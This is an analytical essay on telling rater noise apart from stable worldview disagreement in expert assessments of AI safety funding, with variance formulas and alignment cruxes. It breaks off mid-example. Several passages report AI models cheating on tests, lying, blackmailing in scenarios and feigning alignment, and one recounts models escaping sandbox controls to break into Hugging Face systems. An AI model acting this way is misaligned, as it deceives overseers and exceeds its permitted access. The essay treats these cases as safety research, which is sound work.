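# Worldview disagreement and rater noise in expert assessments of AI safety agendas

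## What is rated and why raters may disagree

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, including human extinction. Philanthropic donors fund much of this work. Few can judge it on their own, so they ask experts which organizations deserve the money, and the experts often give very different answers.

Experts may disagree for two broad reasons. Their ratings may be unreliable, so that the same experts would give different numbers if asked again next month. Or they may hold settled, opposed beliefs about how AI will develop, and each may rate quite consistently based on those beliefs. A funder should respond differently to each case, but the two can look alike in a single table of scores.

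### Who rates, and what they rate

Some of the raters are professional grantmakers and some are outside advisers. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve advisers, called Recommenders, took part in a grant round for the donor Jaan Tallinn. Each Recommender gave every application a marginal utility function, a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do, and adjusted the curves after talking with the others. The round ended with $34.33 million in recommendations, about $29 million of it for AI according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Individual donors also publish their own assessments. Researchers give looser opinions in surveys and interviews. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), 17 respondents answered questions about what the field should be trying to achieve and how.

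A rating is an expert's score or estimate of how much an organization, a grant or an agenda is worth. An agenda is a line of safety research with its own account of how it would reduce risk from AI, and most agendas fall into a few types. Empirical work consists of experiments on current models, such as training a model to deceive and then checking whether further training removes the deception. Interpretability researchers study a neural network's internal activity as well as its answers to try to work out what it is computing. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and what it tends to do, which companies or governments can use when deciding whether it is safe to release. Theoretical researchers, including those in agent foundations, seek a mathematical account of goals and agency that would hold even for systems nobody has built yet. Governance work concerns the laws, standards,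 company rules and international agreements under which people build and use AI.

The 2025 round shows how far apart the advice can be. Its Recommenders were split into a Main Track of six people and two specialized tracks, Freedom and Fairness, of three each. The Main Track recommended $12,000 for PIBBSS, a research organization, while the Freedom Track recommended $1,002,000. For the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Main Track recommended nothing and the Fairness Track $318,000. These are sums of money, not raw ratings, so they may exaggerate the difference of opinion. The tracks had different briefs and budgets, and a Recommender who expects someone else to fund a group has less reason to put money there. Even so, someone thought PIBBSS was worth a million dollars at the margin, which raises the question of who was right.

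Most of these organizations exist to prevent a catastrophe, and nobody can say whether a given one will make the difference. The catastrophe has not happened, and if it never does, nobody will be able to rerun history without that organization to check. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* describes a similar problem in medicine, where a doctor who judges one treatment more likely to work than another cannot observe what the alternative would have done. Doctors can at least run a trial on many patients, but no comparable trial is possible for AI safety organizations because there is only one history to observe.

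Safety agendas produce intermediate results, such as papers, trained researchers, new laws and tests that companies adopt, but raters usually disagree about the value of these results. A rater will count the adoption of a test as a success if they think alarming results would make companies stop, but not if they expect the dangerous systems to pass.

Researchers who study such ratings mostly measure agreement, because they cannot measure accuracy. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that if several people give different answers to the same case, their errors must also differ, whatever the right answer is. At one insurance company, executives expected their underwriters to differ by about 10 percent on the same case, but they differed by about 55 percent. Measuring agreement cannot reveal a mistake that all the raters share.

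### Five sources of disagreement

Suppose ten experts score twenty AI safety organizations from 1 to 10, and any two experts' scores are only weakly correlated. This could have at least five causes.

**Occasion noise** is variation in one rater's judgment of the same item from one time to another. Social Science Space describes a fingerprint analyst who calls a print a match on one occasion and inconclusive on another, based on the same print alone. A change of mind prompted by new information about the case would not count as noise. This distinction matters in AI safety, where a rater who gives an interpretability group a 7 in March and a 5 in September may have been tired the second time, or may have read something relevant over the summer. Public records seldom let anyone check which, because panels change. None of the Main Track Recommenders named in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's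 *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) is among those named for 2025, although three people on the smaller tracks served in both years.

Raters also differ in generosity, so one person's 6 is another's 8. Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, measured this among 12,649 specialists who had graded biomedical papers as good, very good or exceptional on a recommendation site called H1 Connect. In their simplest model, differences in the specialists' overall severity accounted for 26% of the variation in ratings, and differences between the papers for 18%. If every rater scores every organization, a generous rater raises all the scores equally and doesn't change the ranking. But if each organization gets its own two or three raters, those with more generous raters have an advantage.

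Then there is stable personal taste. A rater may always mark up tidy mathematics, or always mark down groups with no senior staff, without any belief about AI behind the preference. In Ward and colleagues' most detailed model, the weight that individual judges put on different features of a paper accounted for 49.5% of the variation, against 7% for the papers and journals together. That is a striking number, and I would not lean on it too heavily—

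the features were tags such as "new finding" or "technical advance", and the judge who rated a paper also chose its tags. A judge who ticks "new finding" for whatever he happens to admire would look, in this model, like a judge with a taste for novelty. When Ward and colleagues shuffled the tags at random the effect fell to 0.6%, which shows that the link between tags and ratings is real but does not show which way it runs.

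A **worldview** can produce an equally stable pattern. It is a set of linked answers that a person holds over time to several **cruxes**, which are questions on which a change of mind would change the person's rating. A **camp** is a group of raters who share a worldview and therefore rate in similar patterns. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) gives an example of a crux. The donor sees a "disturbingly high probability" that researchers will not have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend, by the time superintelligent AI arrives. The donor therefore prefers policy groups, above all those that campaign for governments to pause or slow AI development. If that belief changed, the donor's ratings of many organizations would probably change together. Unlike taste, which belongs to one rater and need not rest on any claim about the world, a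 worldview is shared with other raters and consists of beliefs that can be true or false.

The last source of disagreement, which can look like any of the others, is that raters may be answering different questions. Asked how good an organization is, one expert rates the quality of its past work, another the good that the next $100,000 would do, and a third the chance that its agenda succeeds. A well-funded evaluations group might get a 9 from the first expert and a 3 from the second even if they agree on all the facts. Raters may also disagree about what the words on the scale mean. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, the management scholar Olivier Sibony remarks that people understand a phrase like "an outstanding performer" differently even when they have its definition in front of them.

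A rater who reads the question one way in March and another way in June will seem to show occasion noise. One who reserves the top of the scale for world-historic achievements will seem severe. If everyone trained at the same foundation rates the value of the next dollar while academics rate past work, the table will seem to show two camps. Interviews carry a related risk. *Big Picture AI Safety* warns that respondents who did not express a view did not necessarily reject it, because not every topic came up in every conversation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's utility curves partly address differences in how raters read the question by making every Recommender answer in terms of further dollars.

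### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Kahneman, Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They define noise as unwanted variability in judgments, and divide it by simple arithmetic. Level noise is the differences between raters in how generous they are overall. Pattern noise is the differences between raters in which particular items they favour, beyond overall generosity. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, illustrate it with one reviewer who is always harsher than her peers on quantitative proposals and another who is always harsher on qualitative ones. As Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, set out the sum,

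$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2.$$

Occasion noise sits inside pattern noise, which therefore splits again:

$$\text{pattern noise}^2 = \text{stable pattern noise}^2 + \text{occasion noise}^2.$$

The squares of the terms add because the terms are standard deviations. If level noise and occasion noise are each 1 point on a ten-point scale and stable pattern noise is 2 points, total noise is the square root of 6, or about 2.4 points. Eliminating level noise would only reduce the total to about 2.2.

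This arithmetic does not account for the reasons behind a rating. Suppose two raters are equally generous on average. One believes that alignment needs new theory, and scores theoretical groups three points above the panel's average and empirical groups three points below it. The other believes the opposite and does the reverse. Each would give the same scores next year. Under these equations, their entire disagreement counts as stable pattern noise, just as it would if it came from a fondness for tidy mathematics.

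Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) object to the label for this reason in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*. Researchers in their tradition call the same quantity a "judgment policy", and they hold that it reflects the judge's goals, values, training and experience, so differences in policy are often grounds for "honest differences of opinion". Kahneman leaves some room for this view. He told Nesterak that noise is a problem mainly where an organization wants to speak with one voice, and that a team assembled for its diverse expertise should not produce identical judgments. So whether a split between camps counts as noise depends partly on what the funder wanted from the panel.

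Doherty and colleagues also give a formula that shows why a low level of agreement is hard to interpret. For two people judging the same cases,

$$r \approx G \times R_1 \times R_2,$$

where *r* is the correlation between their judgments, *G* is the similarity of their policies, and each *R* is how consistently one person applies his or her own policy. In a study of 16 insurance managers assessing job candidates, the consistency figures ran from .45 to .70. Two managers at the top of that range with identical policies would still correlate at only .70 × .70 = .49. Two perfectly consistent people whose policies correlated at .49 would agree to exactly the same degree. The formula is rough, because *R* usually comes from a simple linear model, and anything systematic that the model misses gets counted as inconsistency.

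Asking raters to explain their ratings is of limited help because people can misdescribe their own priorities. Doherty and colleagues describe a re-enactment of the negotiations over a 1971 strike at Dow Chemical, in which the negotiators' stated priorities did not match very closely the priorities implied by their ratings of possible contracts. The negotiators were also wrongly confident that they understood the other side's priorities. However, seven of 11 accounting students correctly picked their own policy out of a table of 40, so people may recognize a policy that they cannot describe. An expert who names a crux could likewise be mistaken about what would change his rating.

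### Why the cause matters to a funder

In Kahneman's error equation, the average squared error of a set of judgments equals bias squared plus noise squared, where bias is the error the judgments share. Averaging the scores of *n* independent raters divides the noise term by *n* but does not change the bias. If raters disagree because of random error, a funder can therefore get a more accurate score by hiring more of them, though this may be expensive. Hesselberg and colleagues estimate that the four Norwegian research funders they studied would need at least eight reviewers per application to reach a conventional standard of good reliability, but the funders averaged between three and five.

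Now suppose the disagreement comes from a crux. Half the experts think a theoretical group deserves a 9, half think it deserves a 2, and each score also carries a random error of about 2 points. With two raters from each camp, the average will be 5.5, give or take 1. With fifty from each camp, it will be 5.5, give or take 0.2. The funder then has a precise estimate of a score that neither camp thinks is right. If 80 of the 100 raters had come from the first camp, the average would have been 7.6, solely because of who was on the panel. A large panel makes it easier to see that there are two camps, but it can't show which one is right, because the raters who are wrong about the crux all err in the same direction.

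The remedy depends on why the raters disagree. To reduce random error, a funder can add independent raters or ask them to compare organizations with each other, since Sibony says relative judgments tend to be less noisy than absolute ones. If the raters read the question differently, the funder should rewrite it, which takes little effort. If they disagree over a crux, the funder has to take a view on it, pay for work that might resolve it, or decide how to act while it stays open.

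A funder who mistakes a real split between raters for random error will average the ratings, and may end up backing organizations that everyone finds tolerable over those that one camp has good reason to think vital. The opposite mistake is to treat random error as a clash of worldviews, which may lead a funder to set aside money for apparent schools of thought that would disappear if the same people filled in the form again.

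## How beliefs about alignment change what an organization seems worth

Suppose a funder is comparing two organizations. Organization P runs experiments on current models, and Organization T does theory. How much each is worth depends on whether prosaic alignment methods, which build on today's machine learning techniques and need no new theory of intelligence, will be enough to keep very advanced AI systems safe. If they are, P is worth 10 units and T is worth 1. If they aren't, P is worth 1 and T is worth 6.

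A rater who is 80% confident that prosaic methods suffice values P at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, and T at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.0. A rater who is 20% confident gets 2.8 for P and 5.0 for T. For any confidence *p*,

$$V_P = 1 + 9p, \qquad V_T = 6 - 5p,$$

and the two values are equal at *p* = 5/14, or about 36%. Neither rater has made an error. They accept the same payoffs, and they both did the sum correctly.

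Two raters' rankings are a poor guide to how much they disagree about alignment. Raters at 80% and 40% disagree a lot but both rank P first, while raters at 30% and 42% nearly agree but rank the organizations in opposite orders.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, the alignment researcher starts from a risk of catastrophe of about 10% and supposes that a large, well-informed effort might cut it to 5%. He reckons that one more person could easily contribute a thousandth of that reduction, which is a one in 20,000 chance of averting the catastrophe, and he calls this a good deal. A rater who put the risk at 60% but thought research could remove only one percentage point of it would get one in 100,000 for the same thousandth share, and so could rate the work lower despite being more worried.

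### How hard alignment is

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes the best-known case that alignment is very hard in *AGI Ruin* (2022), which MIRI publishes. He grants that researchers can learn a lot from weak systems, but argues that alignment must already work the first time anyone runs a system capable of killing everyone, because nobody would survive to learn from a failure. He also thinks time is limited, because he expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He doesn't claim that alignment is impossible in principle. He thinks people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He would count any outcome with survivors as a success.

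Christiano accepts much of this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he says that powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and he agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks they can learn a lot about it beforehand. Researchers already have toy models of alignment failures and standards for interpretability that they can't yet meet, so they can work as people do in other technical fields. He also thinks Yudkowsky reads too much into his own lack of success. Society has put very little effort into the problem, and MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) is weak evidence that no such formula exists. Christiano writes that "we mostly don't know how hard the problem is".

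Vanessa Kosoy, a theoretical alignment researcher, draws a pessimistic lesson from that ignorance in *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*. She borrows Yudkowsky's argument that something important a rocket's designers have overlooked is much more likely to blow up the rocket than to improve its fuel efficiency. Christiano replies, in effect, that alignment could be easier than feared in many ways, and that these easier worlds contribute a lot to the chance of survival. The rocket argument works if a good outcome is a narrow target, which is one of the things they disagree about.

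Other organizations decline to pick a point on the scale. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement of strategy by the company that makes the Claude models, describes three scenarios:

- **Optimistic:** Existing techniques are already largely sufficient. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The main risks are misuse and social disruption.
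- **Intermediate:** Catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it. Better training methods and interpretability matter most here.
- **Pessimistic:** Nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Safety researchers contribute by showing that their techniques fail and by raising the alarm.

These scenarios reveal a problem with the example of P and T. Anthropic considers the stakes of its work lower in the optimistic scenario, because catastrophic failures are unlikely whatever it does. So P's value of 10 units applies to the intermediate scenario. Suppose P is worth 2 in the optimistic scenario, 10 in the intermediate one and 1 in the pessimistic one, and two raters are both 80% confident that prosaic methods suffice. The first puts 70% on the optimistic scenario and 10% on the intermediate one, and so values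 P at 2.6. The second swaps those two probabilities and values P at 7.4. If a survey's only question were "will prosaic methods suffice?", the two raters would appear to agree.

According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he believed current alignment strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative work.

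### Whether prosaic methods will keep working

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, gave the pessimistic side of this crux its usual name, the "sharp left turn", in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicts that AI systems will at some point start to work very well in domains far beyond their training, but that their alignment will not carry over to those domains. He compares this to evolution, which selected people for reproducing but still produced people who invented birth control.

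Yudkowsky adds a reason earlier experience might mislead. Developers can't train a system by letting it do lethal things and correcting it afterwards, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope the result carries over to dangerous ones. But a capable enough system may learn to deceive its overseers by acting aligned. If deception appears about as early as the average alignment problem, roughly half of the other problems will first appear after it. Christiano answers that researchers can study deception in advance, and that the later problems matter only if researchers solve it, in which case they can go on to study those too.

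Christiano mainly objects to the left turn itself. He argues that no foreseeable way of building AI requires one big leap from low to high intelligence, because developers keep training their systems as capability gradually rises. He prefers an analogy with animal breeding, and thinks that people deliberately bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human behaviour. Others have attacked the evolutionary analogy too. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, lists Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* among the first-prize essays.

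The review *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* compares Soares's claim with the opposite view, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomous the systems will be and how closely people will supervise them. This is useful to a funder because two raters could argue at length about evolution without noticing that they are imagining different kinds of systems. The review's conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

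Researchers might be able to settle a narrower dispute about supervision. Christiano hopes, among other things, to break a hard task into small steps that human overseers can check. Kosoy doubts this will work outside formal proofs. She says a reader of a long informal argument has to build up a model of how it works and can't do so from a fragment. Christiano thinks that in almost every field, checking work is much easier than producing it. An organization that tested these claims on difficult material would be valuable to both sides.

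### How much time remains

Theory that takes fifteen years to mature is of little use if dangerous systems arrive in five. So a rater who thinks little time remains may value T less, even if he thinks the world badly needs it.

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that AI will change the world quickly once the change begins. Christiano expects the world to become unrecognizable within years of AI first having a large impact, with a real chance that it takes only months. They disagree about what AI will do for researchers during that time. Christiano thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it can greatly speed up alignment research too. Kosoy thinks this is far from obvious, because developers may find it easier to write down a precise objective for making AI more capable than for making it safe. Training would then produce AI that helps with capabilities research before AI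 that helps with safety research.

Kosoy also expects transformative AI later than either man, because in her theoretical work she has identified several properties of human learning that current systems lack. This makes her less hopeful about prosaic methods but more hopeful than Yudkowsky overall. People with her mix of views have the best reasons to fund T.

Some people expect a much longer wait. Another first-prize essay in the contest, by Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, argues that financial markets aren't pricing in such AI within thirty years. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, ran the contest to find challenges to what Schukraft calls "the worldview that informs our AI-related grantmaking". He also writes that a different panel of judges could reasonably have chosen different winners from the 135 entries, so the contest probably had some rater noise.

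### Whether safety work speeds up capabilities

RLHF made language models safer to talk to and much easier to sell. Anthropic reports that people in the field often debate whether it "really" was safety research, and says that it was. Later safety techniques built on it, and developers may have learned from it that making a model safer can also make it more valuable. Anthropic also argues that serious safety research needs frontier models, partly because some dangers may only appear at that scale. It admits that this research could speed up the technology it worries about.

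Kosoy rejects the premise that researchers need to keep advancing. She thinks theory and experiments on already known algorithms are far from exhausted, and that the sane course is to stop increasing capabilities and think. For a rater who agrees, P might do harm. Suppose P's work makes AI more capable, so it is worth −3 instead of 1 if prosaic methods fail. The ranking of P and T then flips at 50% confidence instead of 36%, and the rater at 20% values P at −0.4, which can't be recorded on a form with a scale of 1 to 10.

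### One rater and many agendas

In a follow-up essay, Soares went through the field's proposals one at a time and asked whether each would help with the sharp left turn. This is the clearest real example of a crux shaping a whole set of assessments. He gave verdicts rather than scores, and warned that he might be misrepresenting the people whose plans he described.

He thought most of the proposals failed the test. He wrote that training AI to be truthful would be nice, but that nobody knows how to keep a system aimed at truth, or at anything else, through the turn. He thought that one approach, which trains a second system to report what the first one knows, avoided the problem only by assuming that capabilities would grow slowly under training. Eric Drexler's plan was to avoid the problem by splitting AI into narrow services.

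Soares was kinder to John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that many different minds would arrive at the same basic concepts because of how the world is structured. He thought Wentworth's guess was probably wrong, but that the work at least addressed the right problem. He wanted more interpretability research, but thought current projects weren't ambitious enough to solve the hard problem.

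Even a rater with one dominant crux is judging at least two things, whether an agenda is aimed at the problem and whether it will work. If Soares had given only scores, readers might have mistaken his pessimism about Wentworth's guess for indifference to theory. They might also have taken his low marks for several quite different groups as a sign that he was an unusually harsh rater.

### Raters who share a belief and still disagree

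The two-organization example assumes that raters disagree only about *p*. Their scores can also differ because they disagree about the payoffs, how competent a team is, or whether someone else would fund it anyway.

| Confidence that prosaic methods suffice | Further belief | P | T | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | None | 8.2 | 2.0 | P |
| 80% | P has an 80% chance of getting the money elsewhere | 1.6 | 2.0 | T |
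| 20% | None | 2.8 | 5.0 | T |
| 20% | Theory has only a 30% chance of being ready in time | 2.8 | 1.6 | P |
| 20% | Theory won't solve the hard cases either | 2.8 | 1.0 | P |
| 20% | P's failures would warn the world, and are worth 6 | 6.8 | 5.0 | P |

Several of these beliefs are held by real people. Kosoy's review described Yudkowsky as someone who wants to solve problems on paper, and he objected in a comment. He doesn't expect paper solutions to work, and wants humanity to stop and make people more intelligent before going any further, which is the view in the fifth row of the table. Yudkowsky, the most famous pessimist about prosaic methods, might therefore rank T below P and fund neither. The last row is close to Anthropic's account of the pessimistic scenario, in which the failure of safety techniques could be the evidence that persuades the world to stop.

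Competence affects the ranking in the same way as the chance of other funding. A rater at 80% would rank T first only if he thought P would deliver less than about a quarter of its promised value. A much smaller doubt is enough to change the ranking of the rater at 20%, who puts P first if he expects T to deliver only half its promised value.

Raters can also agree that the field is neglecting the hard part of alignment but disagree about what the hard part is. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* says that most technical safety work makes no progress on the hard part. It describes this view as common, but says there is less agreement about what the hard part is. Christiano has a similar complaint about many safety projects, although he and Soares would probably fund different projects.

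In the table, three of the four raters at 20% put P first, and so does the plain 80% rater. A funder who saw only the rankings could easily assume that the four who put P first share a worldview.

### Proposed schools of thought

Kosoy proposes dividing AI safety researchers into two groups, "Prosers" and "Poets". Prosers are more optimistic, expect gradual progress, and prefer to reproduce problems in the lab and iterate. Poets are more pessimistic, expect sudden jumps, and put more value on theory. She counts Christiano and most safety staff at AI companies as Prosers, and herself and most people at MIRI as Poets. She thinks the disagreement about how suddenly AI will advance underlies several of the others, which would explain why researchers' views on these questions tend to go together.

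Yudkowsky, her leading example of a Poet, rejected both the label and the description, and she amended the text. She also says that few people are purists, and she disagrees with both men on some points.

Another informal sorting, circulated on the forum LessWrong, has five clusters: MIRI, people concerned with structural risks such as the interaction of many AI systems, a moderately optimistic group around a coworking space called Constellation, a prosaic group centred on leaders of AI companies, and researchers close to mainstream machine learning. It puts Christiano in the Constellation cluster and Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, in the prosaic one. Under Kosoy's scheme both would be Prosers. Neither scheme is based on actual ratings, so both are better treated as guesses about which raters might score alike.

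### How the events of 2025 and 2026 bear on the cruxes

Leike gives the optimistic reading of 2025 in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He was nervous early that year because developers were using far more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and the resulting models cheated on coding tests, lied and used blackmail in test scenarios. Anthropic then used one model to put a second into tempting situations and a third to judge the second's behaviour. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved markedly between May and November. Fairly simple additions to the training data reduced one kind of misbehaviour to "essentially 0".

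He doesn't think this settles whether the methods will work on superhuman systems, because researchers are still "on easy mode" and can read and understand what the models produce. But he thinks they may not have to align a superintelligence themselves. They need a model that is about as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do the rest. He believes such a model is in sight. A reader replied that relying on one could remove the safeguard that makes human science reliable. Human scientists make different mistakes and catch each other's, but copies of one model, or closely related models, may all make the same subtle mistake.

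Evan Hubinger, a colleague of Leike's at Anthropic, looked at much the same record two months earlier and gave it a darker title, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He too thinks that most current models are pretty well aligned. At the start of 2024 he had given probabilities for three routes to catastrophic misalignment:

- Scaling up the initial training on text might produce a misaligned model by itself. He gave this 5–10%, and has since lowered it to 1–5%.
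- Reinforcement learning might bring out a misaligned persona. He gave this 10–15%. Researchers have seen it happen, but so far only in forms that are easy to detect.
- Long-horizon reinforcement learning, such as training a model to run a business over months, might select for systems that seek power. He gave this 20–25%, still considers it the most worrying, and says that developers have barely begun such training.

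Hubinger says he lowered only one estimate, the one for the route he had always thought least likely. A commenter on his post disputed his claim that there has been little evidence on the hard parts, arguing that the way developers built today's AI has already shown that intelligence doesn't always look like ruthless optimization.

Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. The same article quotes Leike, Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organization, who all say the hardest test is still to come. A journalist chose these people for an article about changing moods, so their views can't show how far opinion moved in the field as a whole.

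According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models got around the controls isolating them from the internet during cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says the models were running under reduced safeguards and that their actions were misaligned with their assigned tasks. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that if this didn't convince people that misalignment would be a key concern, he didn't know what would (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*).

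Others were less surprised. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander considers the incident a clear case of a misaligned AI going rogue, but also a natural result, since people already knew that models cheat on benchmarks and had become very good at hacking. He also lists milder readings. OpenAI may have botched the test environment, and someone could present the incident as a success for defenders because Hugging Face used another AI to work out what was happening.

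The incident weakens any claim that simple interventions had eliminated such behaviour. It doesn't directly contradict Leike, whose figures were mainly about Anthropic's models in Anthropic's tests, and it doesn't show that prosaic methods fail beyond human level. A rater who thinks like Christiano can point out that people noticed the failure, survived it and can now study it. A rater who thinks like Yudkowsky can answer that he never doubted people would see failures in weaker systems, but doubted that fixing them would help with stronger ones.

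The two would probably disagree in the same way if a company withheld a model that did badly in alignment tests. One would take this as evidence that the tests work, and the other would wonder whether the next model might pass even if it were misaligned. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". In the same post, its author expected that the current speed of progress could be sustained into recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that increasingly drives its own development.

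That forecast matters to the optimists' argument. In a comment under *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, one optimist argued that capabilities will grow fairly smoothly, so developers can learn from each generation of models and add what is missing. He conceded that recursive self-improvement could invalidate this argument. His opponent, who admitted he was being uncharitable, recast it as the claim that no sharp left turn has happened yet, so none ever will.

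Shared evidence has therefore narrowed the disagreement about current models more than the disagreement about later ones. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A rater might start out 20% confident that prosaic methods will suffice, and think that today's models had a 95% chance of behaving well if they do. If he thinks good behaviour was 90% likely even if the methods eventually fail, seeing it raises his confidence only to 21%. If he thinks it was 50% likely in that case, his confidence rises to 32%. He still ranks T above P either way.

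Yudkowsky anticipated this in an old exchange with Christiano on Arbital, where he worried about whether their disagreement could be tested before the "mission-critical stage". Parts of it may be testable by then. Hubinger wants researchers to deliberately train small models on long-horizon tasks to see whether they become power-seeking, before any company does this by accident at scale. Before such experiments are run, raters could state how much each possible result would change their scores.

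## How to tell noise from worldview in a table of ratings

Suppose the average score in a table of ratings is 5. One theoretical group averages a point above that across all raters, and one rater is a point more generous than her colleagues. However, her camp takes three points off theoretical groups. Her own taste for tidy mathematics adds half a point, and her tiredness that afternoon takes half a point off. Her score for the group is 5 + 1 + 1 − 3 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 4, and the funder sees only the 4.

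In general, the score that rater *i* gives organization *j* on occasion *t* is

$$x_{ijt} = \mu + m_j + g_i + c_{k(i)j} + s_{ij} + o_{ijt}.$$

Here *μ* is the overall mean, *m* is the organization's merit and *g* is the rater's generosity. The term *c* is the effect of the rater's camp, *k(i)*, on her rating of that organization, *s* is her stable personal taste, and *o* is occasion noise. Level noise is the variation in *g*. Pattern noise combines *c*, *s* and *o*, so a funder who wants to tell worldview from noise has to separate them.

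"Merit" here means only the part of a score that the raters share. If the raters fall into two camps, merit is the midpoint between the camps' opinions, which may be far from the organization's true value.

The equation also has no term for misreading the question, so a misreading ends up in whichever term it resembles. It doesn't allow for differences in how raters use the scale, either. If one rater spreads her scores from 1 to 10 and another keeps his between 4 and 7, they'll seem to differ in taste even if they rank everything the same way. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) describes a model with two settings for each rater, one that shifts all the rater's scores up or down and one that stretches or shrinks them. A cruder fix is to divide each rater's scores by their standard deviation.

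### The intraclass correlation

The usual measure of agreement is the single-rater intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in ratings that is due to differences between the items rated. If a funder draws raters at random from two equally large camps, then

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_g^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_o^2},$$

where each *σ*² is the variance of one term in the sum. An ICC of 0.2 means that 80% of the variation comes from something other than merit, and there are four candidates for what that is. The ICC can also be low because the organizations are all about equally good. Hesselberg and colleagues found that the Norwegian funder whose reviewers disagreed least also had the lowest ICC, because its applications got such similar scores.

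The ICC comes in several versions. As *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* explains, the one-way version assumes that raters have no systematic biases, while the two-way versions allow for them. The two-way versions treat the raters either as a sample from a larger pool or as the only raters of interest. None of the versions has a separate term for a bias towards particular organizations that half the panel shares.

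### What adding raters does

Psychologists use the Spearman–Brown formula to predict how reliable the average of *k* raters will be, given the single-rater ICC, *r*:

$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

If *r* is 0.25, the average of two raters has a reliability of 0.40, and the average of nine has a reliability of 0.75. Reliability rises because averaging reduces independent errors, as in Kahneman's error equation.

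*Better Together* shows the ordinary case, in which raters judged reports against US standards for intelligence analysis. The reliability of the average rating rose from 0.498 with two raters to 0.608 with three and 0.897 with fifteen. The two-rater figure implies a single-rater ICC of about 0.33, from which the Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.60 for three raters and 0.88 for fifteen. These results show how much a funder can gain from averaging if raters' errors are independent. They aren't a separate test of the formula, because analysts compute single-rater and average-rater ICCs from the same variances.

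The Spearman–Brown formula fails when raters share errors. Suppose merit has a variance of 1, the camp effect has a variance of 2, and taste and occasion noise together have a variance of 1. If the funder recruits six raters from one camp, any two of them will correlate at (1 + 2)/4 = 0.75, because they share both the merit and camp terms. Spearman–Brown then gives a reliability of 0.95 for the six. But merit makes up only 1/(1 + 2 + 1/6) of the variance in their average, or 32%, and adding more raters from the same camp can't raise that above a third.

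### Six raters and five organizations

In the table below, three raters belong to camp A and three to camp B. Members of the same camp give identical scores. The last column shows the same scores reassigned at random.

| Organization | Each rater in camp A | Each rater in camp B | Average | One shuffle (raters 1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6, 2, 6, 2, 6, 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5, 5, 3, 3, 3, 5 |
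| 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2, 6, 6, 2, 2, 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3, 5, 3, 5, 5, 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |

Every rater's average is 4.2, so no rater is more generous than another. Camp A's ratings differ from the five organizations' averages by +2, +1, −2, −1 and 0 points, and camp B's differ by the same amounts with the signs reversed. The camp effect accounts for 93% of the variation in the table, and merit accounts for the other 7%.

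To estimate the one-way ICC, an analyst compares two quantities. One is the variance of the five averages multiplied by the number of raters, which is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The other is the average variance among the six scores for the same organization, which is 2.4. Then

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{1.2 - 2.4}{1.2 + 5 \times 2.4} \approx -0.09.$$

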